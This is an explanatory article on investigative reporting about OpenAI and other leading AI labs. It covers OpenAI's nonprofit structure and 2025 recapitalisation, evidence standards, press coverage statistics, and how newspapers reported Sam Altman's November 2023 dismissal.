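# Investigative journalism on OpenAI and the other leading AI labs

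## What is this reporting, and what does a reader need to know first?

Since late 2023, reporters have published contracts, internal memos and insiders' accounts that the largest AI companies had kept private. Most of this work concerns OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The reporting increased in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Reporters have since drawn on leaked documents, former employees and, in the spring of 2026, three weeks of testimony in a federal court.

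The leading labs are the five US companies that build the most capable or most widely used AI models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and in May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put its value at $852 billion. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a vice president at OpenAI until 2020. Google, which bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, makes the Gemini models. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and has built an AI assistant into all three. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it.

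### Investigative reporting and routine coverage

Investigative reporting on a company uses documents, insiders or records to establish facts that the company has not disclosed. Routine coverage begins with what the company makes public, such as a launch, a funding round or an interview. A training manual from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes a similar distinction between reporters who rely on material that others supply and reporters who gather their own. Hunter (2026), in *Story-Based Inquiry*, a manual published by UNESCO, adds that facts can be hidden unintentionally. A fact can go unnoticed in a public file for years because nobody has connected it with anything else.

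Coverage of OpenAI includes both routine and investigative reporting. In March 2026 the nonprofit that controls the company pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) is routine coverage of that pledge and includes a statement from the board's chair. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. OpenAI had announced nothing about the agreement, so Piper had to get the story from former staff and the documents themselves.

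The distinction is less clear than the two examples suggest. The WTOP News article also drew on tax filings, which showed that the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the commercial arm was created. Hunter cites the journalist Bill Dedman's point that a story written to a daily deadline can still contain a paragraph that results from investigation.

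Some professionals define investigative journalism more strictly. *What Is Investigative Journalism?*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), warns against confusing it with "leak journalism", meaning quick scoops based on a leaked document or tip. A fair amount of the reporting on AI labs fits that description. It still tells the public something the company had not, so it belongs in the subject, but a reader should ask how much work the reporter did after receiving the leak. Hunter wants more than one source for every fact, and he wants reporters to start from a hypothesis and drop it if the evidence contradicts it. He describes an editor who told him to prove that doctors were killing premature babies. The records led him to nearly the opposite story, about a law that forbade doctors to deny care to disabled newborns while legislators cut the budgets of the institutions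 that would look after them.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Many of the later stories are hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual legal structure. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and they set up a commercial subsidiary that OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit parent.

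The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the mission came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake.

That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.

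Humanity cannot enforce such a duty itself, so others must act on its behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in this case as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. The duty was therefore legally enforceable, although in practice enforcement depended on these two officials and the directors themselves.

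This is why the chief executive's honesty became a public question. OpenAI (2023) said that the board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in its responsibilities. At an ordinary company, such a complaint would mainly concern shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to the public. Three of the four remaining directors had their main jobs elsewhere, and outside directors depend heavily on what managers tell them. If the chief executive withheld or shaded information, then despite its formal powers, the only body with a duty to the public could not do its job.

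In May 2023, Altman also testified to Congress that the nonprofit's control and the independent board were among the safeguards that kept OpenAI to its mission. The critics' open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes this testimony at length. Because Altman presented the board to legislators as a safeguard, outsiders have good reason to care what he tells it.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman counts against his view, since the board plainly did use its power, but the decision lasted only days, which also weakens the case that the board had real control.

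### The change of October 2025

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to that dismissal and return. The company also had a financial reason to restructure. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofits, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the sum into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business.

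The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The two attorneys general pressed for changes, and critics, including former employees, objected publicly. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The company completed a revised version of the plan on 28 October 2025.

Under it, the commercial arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must consider more than shareholders' interests, but as the scholar in Mint points out, they decide how to weigh those other interests and what to report about them. The caps on profit were removed, and everyone now holds ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at the time of the change: 26% for the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

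Those percentages are easy to misread. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had ceded "74% control", while Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as chair of the board that the nonprofit "remains in control". On the legal position Taylor is closer to the mark. The 26% is a share of the company's value. Control runs through a special class of stock, and the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) sets out what it confers:

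- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

It is less clear whether this amounts to independent oversight, because mostly the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the change, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also joined the company's board. OpenAI committed to moving one more director off the company's board within a year. The directors are therefore mostly overseeing themselves, and their candour with one another still matters.

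The nonprofit is also useful to reporters because it has to file tax forms. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times article on the first filing since the change. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

### Kinds of evidence, and their limits

Named sources put their reputations behind their claims, and readers can look up who they are and what they stand to gain. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he left in 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". We know from the post alone that someone in a position to judge held that opinion, but not which decisions he had in mind or whether colleagues would agree. His later move to Anthropic,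 a competitor, is also relevant.

An anonymous source is someone whose name the reporter knows but does not publish. Several such sources with first-hand knowledge can establish that a meeting took place or that a manager gave an order, as long as they did not all hear it from the same colleague. Readers can't check whether the sources are independent or weigh their motives, so they have to trust the newsroom. Some facts about private companies will only come out through anonymous sources.

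Leaked documents are better evidence of wording than of the circumstances around it. A leaked contract, if genuine, establishes its terms but not whether anyone enforced them or which executives had read them, and the person who leaked it chose what to leave out. Public records also have limits. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine tax forms, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. The forms prove that the wording changed, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI's conduct did. They are also an incomplete record of the stated mission. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development of AGI, and OpenAI agreed to keep the mission in its certificate of incorporation.

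Court records can contain evidence that reporters have no power to compel. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Altman acknowledged under cross-examination at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI that he had "told the occasional lie". But lawyers select testimony to help their side win, and the complaint that opens a lawsuit contains only one side's allegations.

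People also tend to read too much into a verdict. The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. Because the verdict neither cleared OpenAI of Musk's central charge nor upheld it, readers have to judge the testimony on its own merits.

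A last mistake to avoid is counting the same evidence twice. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, released the "OpenAI Files", a long compilation of material from legal complaints, social media posts, open letters and press reports. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that news outlets had already published much of it. Such a compilation is useful as an index, but a claim that first appears in an article and is then repeated in a complaint and a compilation still has only one source.

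### Why equity gives a company a hold over people who have left

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would attract staff with "startup-like equity". In such arrangements, a company usually promises a new employee a stake, which the employee earns in instalments by staying. The part already earned is called vested equity. Someone who leaves a listed company can generally sell vested shares on any trading day. OpenAI was still preparing for its first public share sale in May 2026, so its former employees had no such market. Holders of private stock usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale of shares for cash, and the company has a large say in when it happens and who can take part.

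Piper's reporting in 2024 examined how much power OpenAI's contracts gave it over former employees through their equity. An engineer might resign with $2 million in vested equity and $50,000 in the bank. She cannot pay a mortgage with the shares until she is allowed to sell them. If her old employer can exclude her from the next sale or cancel her stake, it still controls nearly everything she earned there. Even if nobody threatens her, suspecting that a critical interview might cost her the money can be enough to keep her quiet.

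Equity also helps explain why so many insiders ask for anonymity, and it gives people who still hold shares a reason to play down trouble, since bad news could lower the price. A stock market listing would give the company less power over former staff, because they could then sell their shares without its help once any initial restrictions had expired.

### The main investigations, November 2023 to late 2026

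Most of these entries are works of journalism. The list also includes one compilation and one trial, because later reporting leaned on both.

- 19 November 2023: Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in The Atlantic, on the conflicts inside OpenAI.
- 22 November 2023: Reuters, on what OpenAI researchers told the board before Altman's dismissal.
- 17 and 22 May 2024: Kelsey Piper in Vox, on OpenAI's exit agreements.
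- 21 May 2024: Jeremy Kahn in Fortune, on computing power for the superalignment team.
- 4 July 2024: Cade Metz in The New York Times, on a security breach at OpenAI.
- 12 July 2024: The Washington Post, on the safety testing of an OpenAI model.
- 13 July 2024: The Washington Post, on a complaint to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's contracts.
- 21 January 2025: The Washington Post, on Google's AI business with Israel's military.
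- 28 March 2025: Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal, on Altman's dismissal.
- May 2025: Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, on the history of OpenAI.
- June 2025: the "OpenAI Files", on governance and leadership at the company.
- 14 August 2025: Jeff Horwitz in Reuters, on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots.
- 20 August 2025: Forbes, on the privacy of conversations with xAI's Grok.
- 23 November 2025: Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries in The New York Times, on OpenAI and users in mental distress.
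- February 2026: Fortune, on OpenAI's mission statement in its tax forms.
- March 2026: Fortune, on unpublished Anthropic files.
- April 2026: Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, on Altman's record.
- April and May 2026: the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, with sworn testimony from its founders.
- 1 December 2026: The New York Times, on the OpenAI Foundation's tax filing.

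## How concentrated is press attention on a few companies, and why?

Of seventeen well-known investigations into AI companies published between November 2023 and December 2026, thirteen are about OpenAI, and there is one each about Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. These seventeen were not chosen systematically, so the tally proves little. Systematic counts exist only for AI news of every kind, most of which is routine coverage. OpenAI also ranks first in those counts, but its lead over the next company nearly disappeared in 2026.

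### Counts of AI coverage

The most useful recent counts come from CARMA, a firm that tracks press coverage for corporate clients. For 2025 it analysed 12,000 articles from 500 major news outlets in 37 countries. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic had 4%. Among products, ChatGPT featured in 36% of all coverage, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 19%, Google's Gemini in 11% and Claude in 4%. The product percentages can overlap because one article can feature several chatbots, while the company percentages are shares of a fixed total.

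In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) repeated CARMA's count for January to June 2026, using 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets. OpenAI had a 21% share. Anthropic rose from eighth place to second with 17%, ahead of Google with 16%. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had 9% each, xAI had 6%, Meta 4% and DeepSeek 2%. The five leading labs together had about 65%.

The shares of the fifteen companies in that ranking add up to 100%, so every other developer's share either rounded to zero or was left out of the calculation. The French developer Mistral is not in the ranking, although its chief executive received 1% of the coverage of AI leaders. Musk, Altman and Amodei together received 75% of that coverage.

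These figures should be read with care, partly because CARMA is a commercial firm whose report on 2025, *Hype, hope or harm?*, is aimed at "communications leaders" who look after a company's reputation. Sanchis also gives the sample sizes without explaining how CARMA chose the articles, and the choice matters a great deal. Twelve thousand articles from 500 outlets is two per outlet per month. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, found that 13 Brazilian outlets published 14.7 articles a day in which AI was a central subject, or more than one per outlet per day. If other countries are like Brazil, CARMA looked at a small fraction of what its outlets published about AI.

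A change from 22% to 21% is therefore not meaningful, while one from 4% to 17% is too large to put down to chance, though CARMA also added countries between the two counts. The bigger limitation for studying investigative reporting is that CARMA counts all articles equally, whether they are rewritten press releases or took half a year to report.

Earlier academic research found a similar imbalance, though its method exaggerated it. For *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, Karanouh (2023) collected 10,902 headlines from the first four months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. "ChatGPT" appeared 2,041 times, "Google" 476, "Microsoft" 441 and "OpenAI" 216. But "ChatGPT" was one of the three search terms, so its count was bound to be high. The comparison between the companies is fairer, and OpenAI was named least often. Headline writers evidently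 expected readers to know the product but not its maker.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on 24,827 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023. The search terms included general phrases such as "large language model" and the names of models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Claude, so articles about Anthropic were less likely to be included. About an eighth of the items (3,076) came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and hardly any of these items are journalism.

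Hernandes and Corsi searched for the Portuguese for "artificial intelligence" rather than for company names. In 3,560 Brazilian articles from July 2023 to February 2024, they counted 2,536 mentions of OpenAI, 2,465 of Google, 1,944 of Microsoft and 804 of Meta. Anthropic was not among the twenty most frequent names. Google's near-tie with OpenAI suggests that OpenAI's lead in general AI news was never as large as its lead in investigations appears to be.

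A small group of reporters also wrote a disproportionate share of AI coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes a 2022 study by Nguyen and Hekman, which identified these "AI alpha journalists" in 3,098 articles that four American and British outlets published over 11 years. Cade Metz, who later reported the 2024 story about a security breach at OpenAI, wrote more than 200 of the articles, or about one in fifteen. His share has probably fallen since then. The data predate ChatGPT, and Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage rose tenfold in the six months after its launch, which must have brought many new reporters to the subject.

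### Coverage compared with revenue and users

OpenAI is a large company, so it can be expected to get more press coverage than smaller AI companies. It is fairer to judge its share of coverage against its size than against an equal share for every company.

In 2025 OpenAI got 22% of coverage and Anthropic got 4%, a ratio of 5.5. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) had roughly doubled since the end of 2025 to more than $40 billion in August 2026, which puts the earlier figure at about $20 billion. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, so OpenAI was about 2.2 times as large by revenue. Relative to revenue, OpenAI therefore got about 2.5 times as much coverage as Anthropic (5.5 divided by 2.2).

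Run rates are an unreliable way to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two companies calculate them differently. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI got $70 billion for September 2026, when OpenAI's own figure was about $50 billion.

Revenue actually received over the year is a better measure. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports $13.07 billion for OpenAI, which agrees with the Financial Times figure cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports $4.585 billion for Anthropic, citing the company's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. On these figures, OpenAI's revenue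 was 2.9 times Anthropic's, and coverage was only 1.9 times more lopsided than revenue.

By 2026 OpenAI appears to have fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, but it still had slightly more coverage. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. OpenAI's has to be estimated. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second, which implies about $6.7 billion for the second. If the first quarter was no better than the second, OpenAI took in at most about $13.3 billion over the half-year.

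OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much larger in users than in press coverage. Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, estimated that at the end of May 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 662 million and Claude had 245 million, according to Ground News' *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% for First Time*. ChatGPT had about 4.5 times as many users as Claude, while OpenAI had only 1.2 times as much coverage as Anthropic.

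| Measure of size | OpenAI's size relative to Anthropic's | OpenAI's coverage relative to Anthropic's | Coverage ratio divided by size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | 2.2 | 5.5 (2025) | 2.5 |
| Revenue, 2025 | 2.9 | 5.5 (2025) | 1.9 |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 0.8 at most | 1.2 (first half of 2026) | 1.5 at least |
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 4.5 | 1.2 (first half of 2026) | 0.3 |

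A figure above 1 in the last column means that OpenAI received more coverage than its size would predict. It received more than its revenue would predict in both years, but much less than its user numbers would predict in 2026. Comparable user estimates for 2025 are missing, but Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's market share fell from more than half in January 2026 to 46.4% in May as people turned to rivals. ChatGPT may therefore have had more than 4.5 times as many users as Claude in 2025, in which case a coverage ratio of 5.5 was not obviously excessive.

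The answer depends on the year and on what the coverage is for. Coverage should be compared with user numbers if its purpose is to warn people about products they use, while revenue is a better measure if the concern is economic power. Neither measure helps much if the concern is what the most capable models could do, since a company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

Coverage is also concentrated partly because the industry is. Based on the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, all the other start-ups counted earned only 11% of the revenue. That may explain why small developers get little attention, but it can't explain why Anthropic's share of coverage was 4% in one year and 17% in the next half-year.

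### Testing the explanations

Six explanations are plausible, and each works for some companies better than for others.

Nearly everyone has heard of ChatGPT, so a story about its maker has a ready audience. This fits OpenAI's heavy coverage and the early headlines, which named ChatGPT far more often than OpenAI. It doesn't explain why Meta had only 4% of coverage in the first half of 2026 despite the AI assistant in its apps, though readers and reporters may think of an assistant inside WhatsApp as part of WhatsApp. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic overtook Google in coverage while Claude had little more than a third of Gemini's users.

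Reporters can also measure OpenAI against its promise to benefit humanity. Fortune would have had no story about the changing mission statement in OpenAI's tax forms if the company had only ever promised to make money. But Anthropic made a similar promise and for a long time attracted little attention, receiving 4% of the coverage in 2025. It is a public benefit corporation, as the name on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) indicates, and it had presented itself as the safety-minded lab for years before 2026.

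Sanchis credits the later rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI. She argues that the company's statements about safety became interesting once it suffered for standing by them. I think this is plausible, and OpenAI's history is consistent with it, because its mission drew the most scrutiny when the board dismissed Altman and when the company tried to restructure. But Sanchis did not test this against other explanations. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, and growth like that would attract reporters anyway. CARMA is also not neutral, because it sells advice on reputation and concludes from Anthropic's rise that companies should live up to their values.

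Disaffected staff may also help explain the attention on OpenAI. The company's divisions became public in November 2023, and former employees have since criticised it under their own names. People who leave after a disagreement have first-hand knowledge, a reason to talk and, once the question of their equity is settled, less to lose. DeepSeek received heavy coverage in 2025 without a comparable stream of insiders. CARMA connects that coverage with government bans and geopolitical scrutiny, which reporters could cover from official announcements. This weakens the case that disaffected staff cause coverage in general, but hardly weakens the case that they cause investigations. Close coverage could also encourage unhappy employees to talk, since they can easily find reporters who already follow the company.

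Lawsuits can also bring a company press coverage, as Musk's suit against OpenAI did. But a large case isn't enough. In 2025 Anthropic recorded a $1.5 billion settlement in Bartz, a copyright suit brought by book authors, yet it had 4% of coverage that year. The case settled before trial, so reporters had no cross-examination of executives to quote. Who is suing also matters. Musk had 30% of the coverage of AI leaders in the first half of 2026, and his suit would have filled the courtroom whatever the documents contained.

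The time needed to build sources is probably less visible to readers than any of this. As an invented example, suppose a reporter needs six months to win the trust of people inside a company, and then one month for each story. Five stories about one company would take eleven months, while one story about each of five companies would take thirty-five. A newsroom with a limited budget will keep returning to the company where it already has sources, even if it suspects there is more to find at others. Long inquiries such as The New Yorker's into Altman suggest that the initial effort is substantial.

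Hernandes and Corsi note that specialist reporters are expensive and therefore rare, and that the generalists who replace them tend to write less critically. Marisa Porto, who studies the news business at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that newsrooms under economic pressure struggle to pay for deeper reporting. She thinks follow-up stories about whether a product worked and whether people adopted it suffer most.

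OpenAI fits the explanation based on the effort of finding sources, because several reporters made contacts while covering its first big stories in 2023 and could use them again. Anthropic fits it less well in the autumn of 2026, when reporters found sources on a company that had previously been investigated much less. Reuters published a series of exclusives about the contents of Anthropic's IPO filing before the company released it, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* notes that the filing confirmed them. An IPO makes finding sources easier because bankers, lawyers and prospective investors learn things that only staff knew before. The effort therefore depends partly on how many outsiders have the information. It should be greatest at a small private company with a few loyal investors, where the likely readership is also smallest.

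Finally, newsrooms follow each other. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described a "swarming effect" to Straight Arrow News, in which journalists feel that the whole world is discussing a subject because everyone in their social media feed is. Hernandes and Corsi found a similar pattern in Brazil, where the daily output of every pair of the ten most prolific outlets tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.73 (1 would mean perfect agreement). On the busiest day, 13 July 2023, 19 of 53 articles were about the launch of Google's Bard chatbot in Brazil.

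Correlation between outlets' coverage doesn't prove imitation, because newsrooms that never read each other would still all cover a major launch. The Brazilian articles do contain some direct evidence of borrowing. "The New York Times" was their most common four-word phrase, partly because outlets bought its stories or repeated its reporting, although other mentions concerned the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI.

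DeepSeek looks like a case of swarming, in which the press crowds around a subject and then moves on. The company featured in 19% of coverage in 2025, and its share was 2% in the first half of 2026. Those figures come from different kinds of count, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the interest passed. Swarming doesn't explain the attention to OpenAI, whose share was about the same in both periods. That attention must have a more lasting cause, and a familiar product and a supply of willing sources both seem more likely explanations.

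I think OpenAI's product explains most of its routine coverage, while insiders and the difficulty of replacing them explain more of its investigative coverage. The lawsuits then added documents to a story that reporters were already following. This is a judgement, because nobody has collected the data needed to test it.

### How to count investigations

There appears to be no published count of investigative articles about each company. Academic studies have mostly addressed other questions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares the AI risks that outlets cover across countries and, within the United States, across political leanings. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that found their AI coverage more critical than the usual complaints about hype would suggest. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical,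 helps build up the AI hype*, observes that industry sources tend to lead the reporting. None of this can substitute for a count of investigations, because a newspaper can be critical in tone without having uncovered anything.

Existing samples are also too small. If one AI article in a hundred is investigative, CARMA's 6,006 articles from 2026 contain about sixty investigations. A company with 2% of them would have about one, and a smaller developer would almost certainly have none. A researcher would need to collect everything that a fixed list of outlets published about AI over several years. The list would need to include local newspapers and the specialist technology press as well as well-known outlets, since a small developer is more likely to interest a reporter in its own city.

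The search should use the names of perhaps thirty companies, chosen in advance and including small ones, to avoid the bias that kept Claude out of earlier data. It should exclude press releases and duplicate articles. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 of their 15,539 articles as complete or near duplicates, so leaving duplicates in would badly distort the totals.

Two people would then independently read each remaining article and classify it as investigative or routine. Their agreement can be measured on a standard scale, where anything above 0.8 counts as good. Xian and colleagues reached 0.88, but they were sorting articles by topic, which is easier. The hard cases would be short scoops about funding or hiring, which often rely on insiders but reveal little that the company wasn't about to announce. I would count them separately.

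The researcher also needs to separate first reports from follow-ups. After Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, other outlets wrote about them too, and treating each article as a separate investigation would count one discovery dozens of times. The researcher could then divide each company's total of first reports by its revenue and by its number of users, as in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, to see whether investigations are more concentrated than routine news.

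Even a careful count would include only published stories. It would miss the work of a reporter who spends two months on a little-known developer, finds nobody willing to talk and gives up. Finding out how often that happens would require interviewing editors about the projects they abandoned.

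## Did the press get the November 2023 board crisis right?

The press mostly got the crisis right, but slowly. Reporters took about three weeks to settle on the right kind of explanation and sixteen months to describe the main document behind the firing. The directors' later testimony does not support the best-known story of the first week, about a research advance called Q*.

The crisis is an unusually good test of reporting on OpenAI because several of the people involved have since described it under oath. Readers can compare what anonymous sources told newspapers in 2023 with what named witnesses testified to in 2025 and 2026. The comparison works better for plain facts, such as who sent a document to whom, than for motives, on which the witnesses still disagree.

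### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned within hours. They gave no examples to support their statement that Altman was "not consistently candid". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

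Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that Altman and Brockman would join his company, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

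The two sides in Musk's lawsuit still disagree about how much Microsoft had to do with Altman's return. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded the return and said he had tried to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff maintained that Nadella was instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board.

### The first week's explanations

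The directors refused to elaborate, so reporters had to work out the reason from people, most of whom hadn't been part of the board's discussions. Cade Metz of The New York Times wrote about a philosophical rift among the people building AI. The Wall Street Journal pointed to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about advanced AI. Bloomberg reported that Altman had been trying to raise billions of dollars in the Middle East for a new chip company. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, in The Atlantic, traced the conflict to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier.

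There was already some evidence that the board had not removed Altman over safety. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff on the Saturday that the decision was unrelated to the company's safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Both men wanted to calm the company, so their statements should be treated with caution, but neither had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation.

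Of that week's coverage, the article Metz and colleagues published in The New York Times on 21 November has held up best. They reported that Altman had confronted Toner over a research paper in which she discussed OpenAI, that senior people including Sutskever had then discussed removing her from the board, and that the directors had argued for months over who should fill its empty seats. Two years later Sutskever confirmed the part about himself, testifying that he had talked with Altman about asking Toner to leave and had supported the idea at least once. He remembered the paper as praising Anthropic and thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it.

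The same article described a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also remembered this and thought she had put it "even more directly". So within four days of the firing, a newspaper relying on unnamed sources had reported a private conversation substantially correctly.

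In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever supported removing Toner, and within weeks he joined her in removing Altman, which makes it hard to divide the board into two camps.

### The Q* report

On 22 November Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at OpenAI believed that a project called Q* might be a step towards artificial general intelligence, because the model could solve certain mathematical problems, although only at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had two sources for the letter, but its reporters had not seen a copy, and the researchers said to have written it did not respond to them. Reuters described the letter as one of several factors in the firing, but much of the later discussion left that out.

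The Verge contradicted the story almost at once. Its source, also anonymous, said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the decision. Readers then had two anonymous sources supporting the story, one disputing it, and no document to check them against.

The report made two claims, and later evidence supports one better than the other. The project was real. A week after his return, Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which suggests that the information was not invented. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was continuing the work under the name Strawberry. In September, the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

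Testimony has undermined the claim that the discovery helped cause the firing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that concerned his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever, the director closest to the research, would have known of a breakthrough before the others, yet the grievances he discussed in his deposition were about how Altman treated colleagues. A letter may exist, but there is no good reason to think that it got Altman fired.

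### From ideology to management

By December the coverage had shifted from philosophy to Altman's leadership. Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported that complaints from senior employees had been a major factor in the board's decision, and that some of them had described Altman as psychologically abusive. Tripp Mickle and colleagues at The New York Times described executives and directors turning on one another over his leadership. The Wall Street Journal wrote that he had lost the confidence of top leaders at all three organisations he had run.

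The testimony supports the core of these accounts. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner said that the decision began when Sutskever, a senior employee, confided his concerns to her. But Sutskever and Murati have spoken under oath about lying and about setting executives against each other, which isn't the same accusation as being "psychologically abusive."

The agreement between these three newspapers is weaker evidence than it looks. Only a handful of people knew why the board had acted, so the newspapers may well have relied on the same two or three sources.

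On 7 March 2024 Mike Isaac and colleagues at The New York Times identified Murati as one of those senior employees. They reported that she had written Altman a memo with questions about his management and had taken her concerns to the board. Murati replied in a message to staff that she had never approached the board about him. She wrote that directors had come to her with questions, and that she had told them only things Altman already knew. She also denied supporting the firing.

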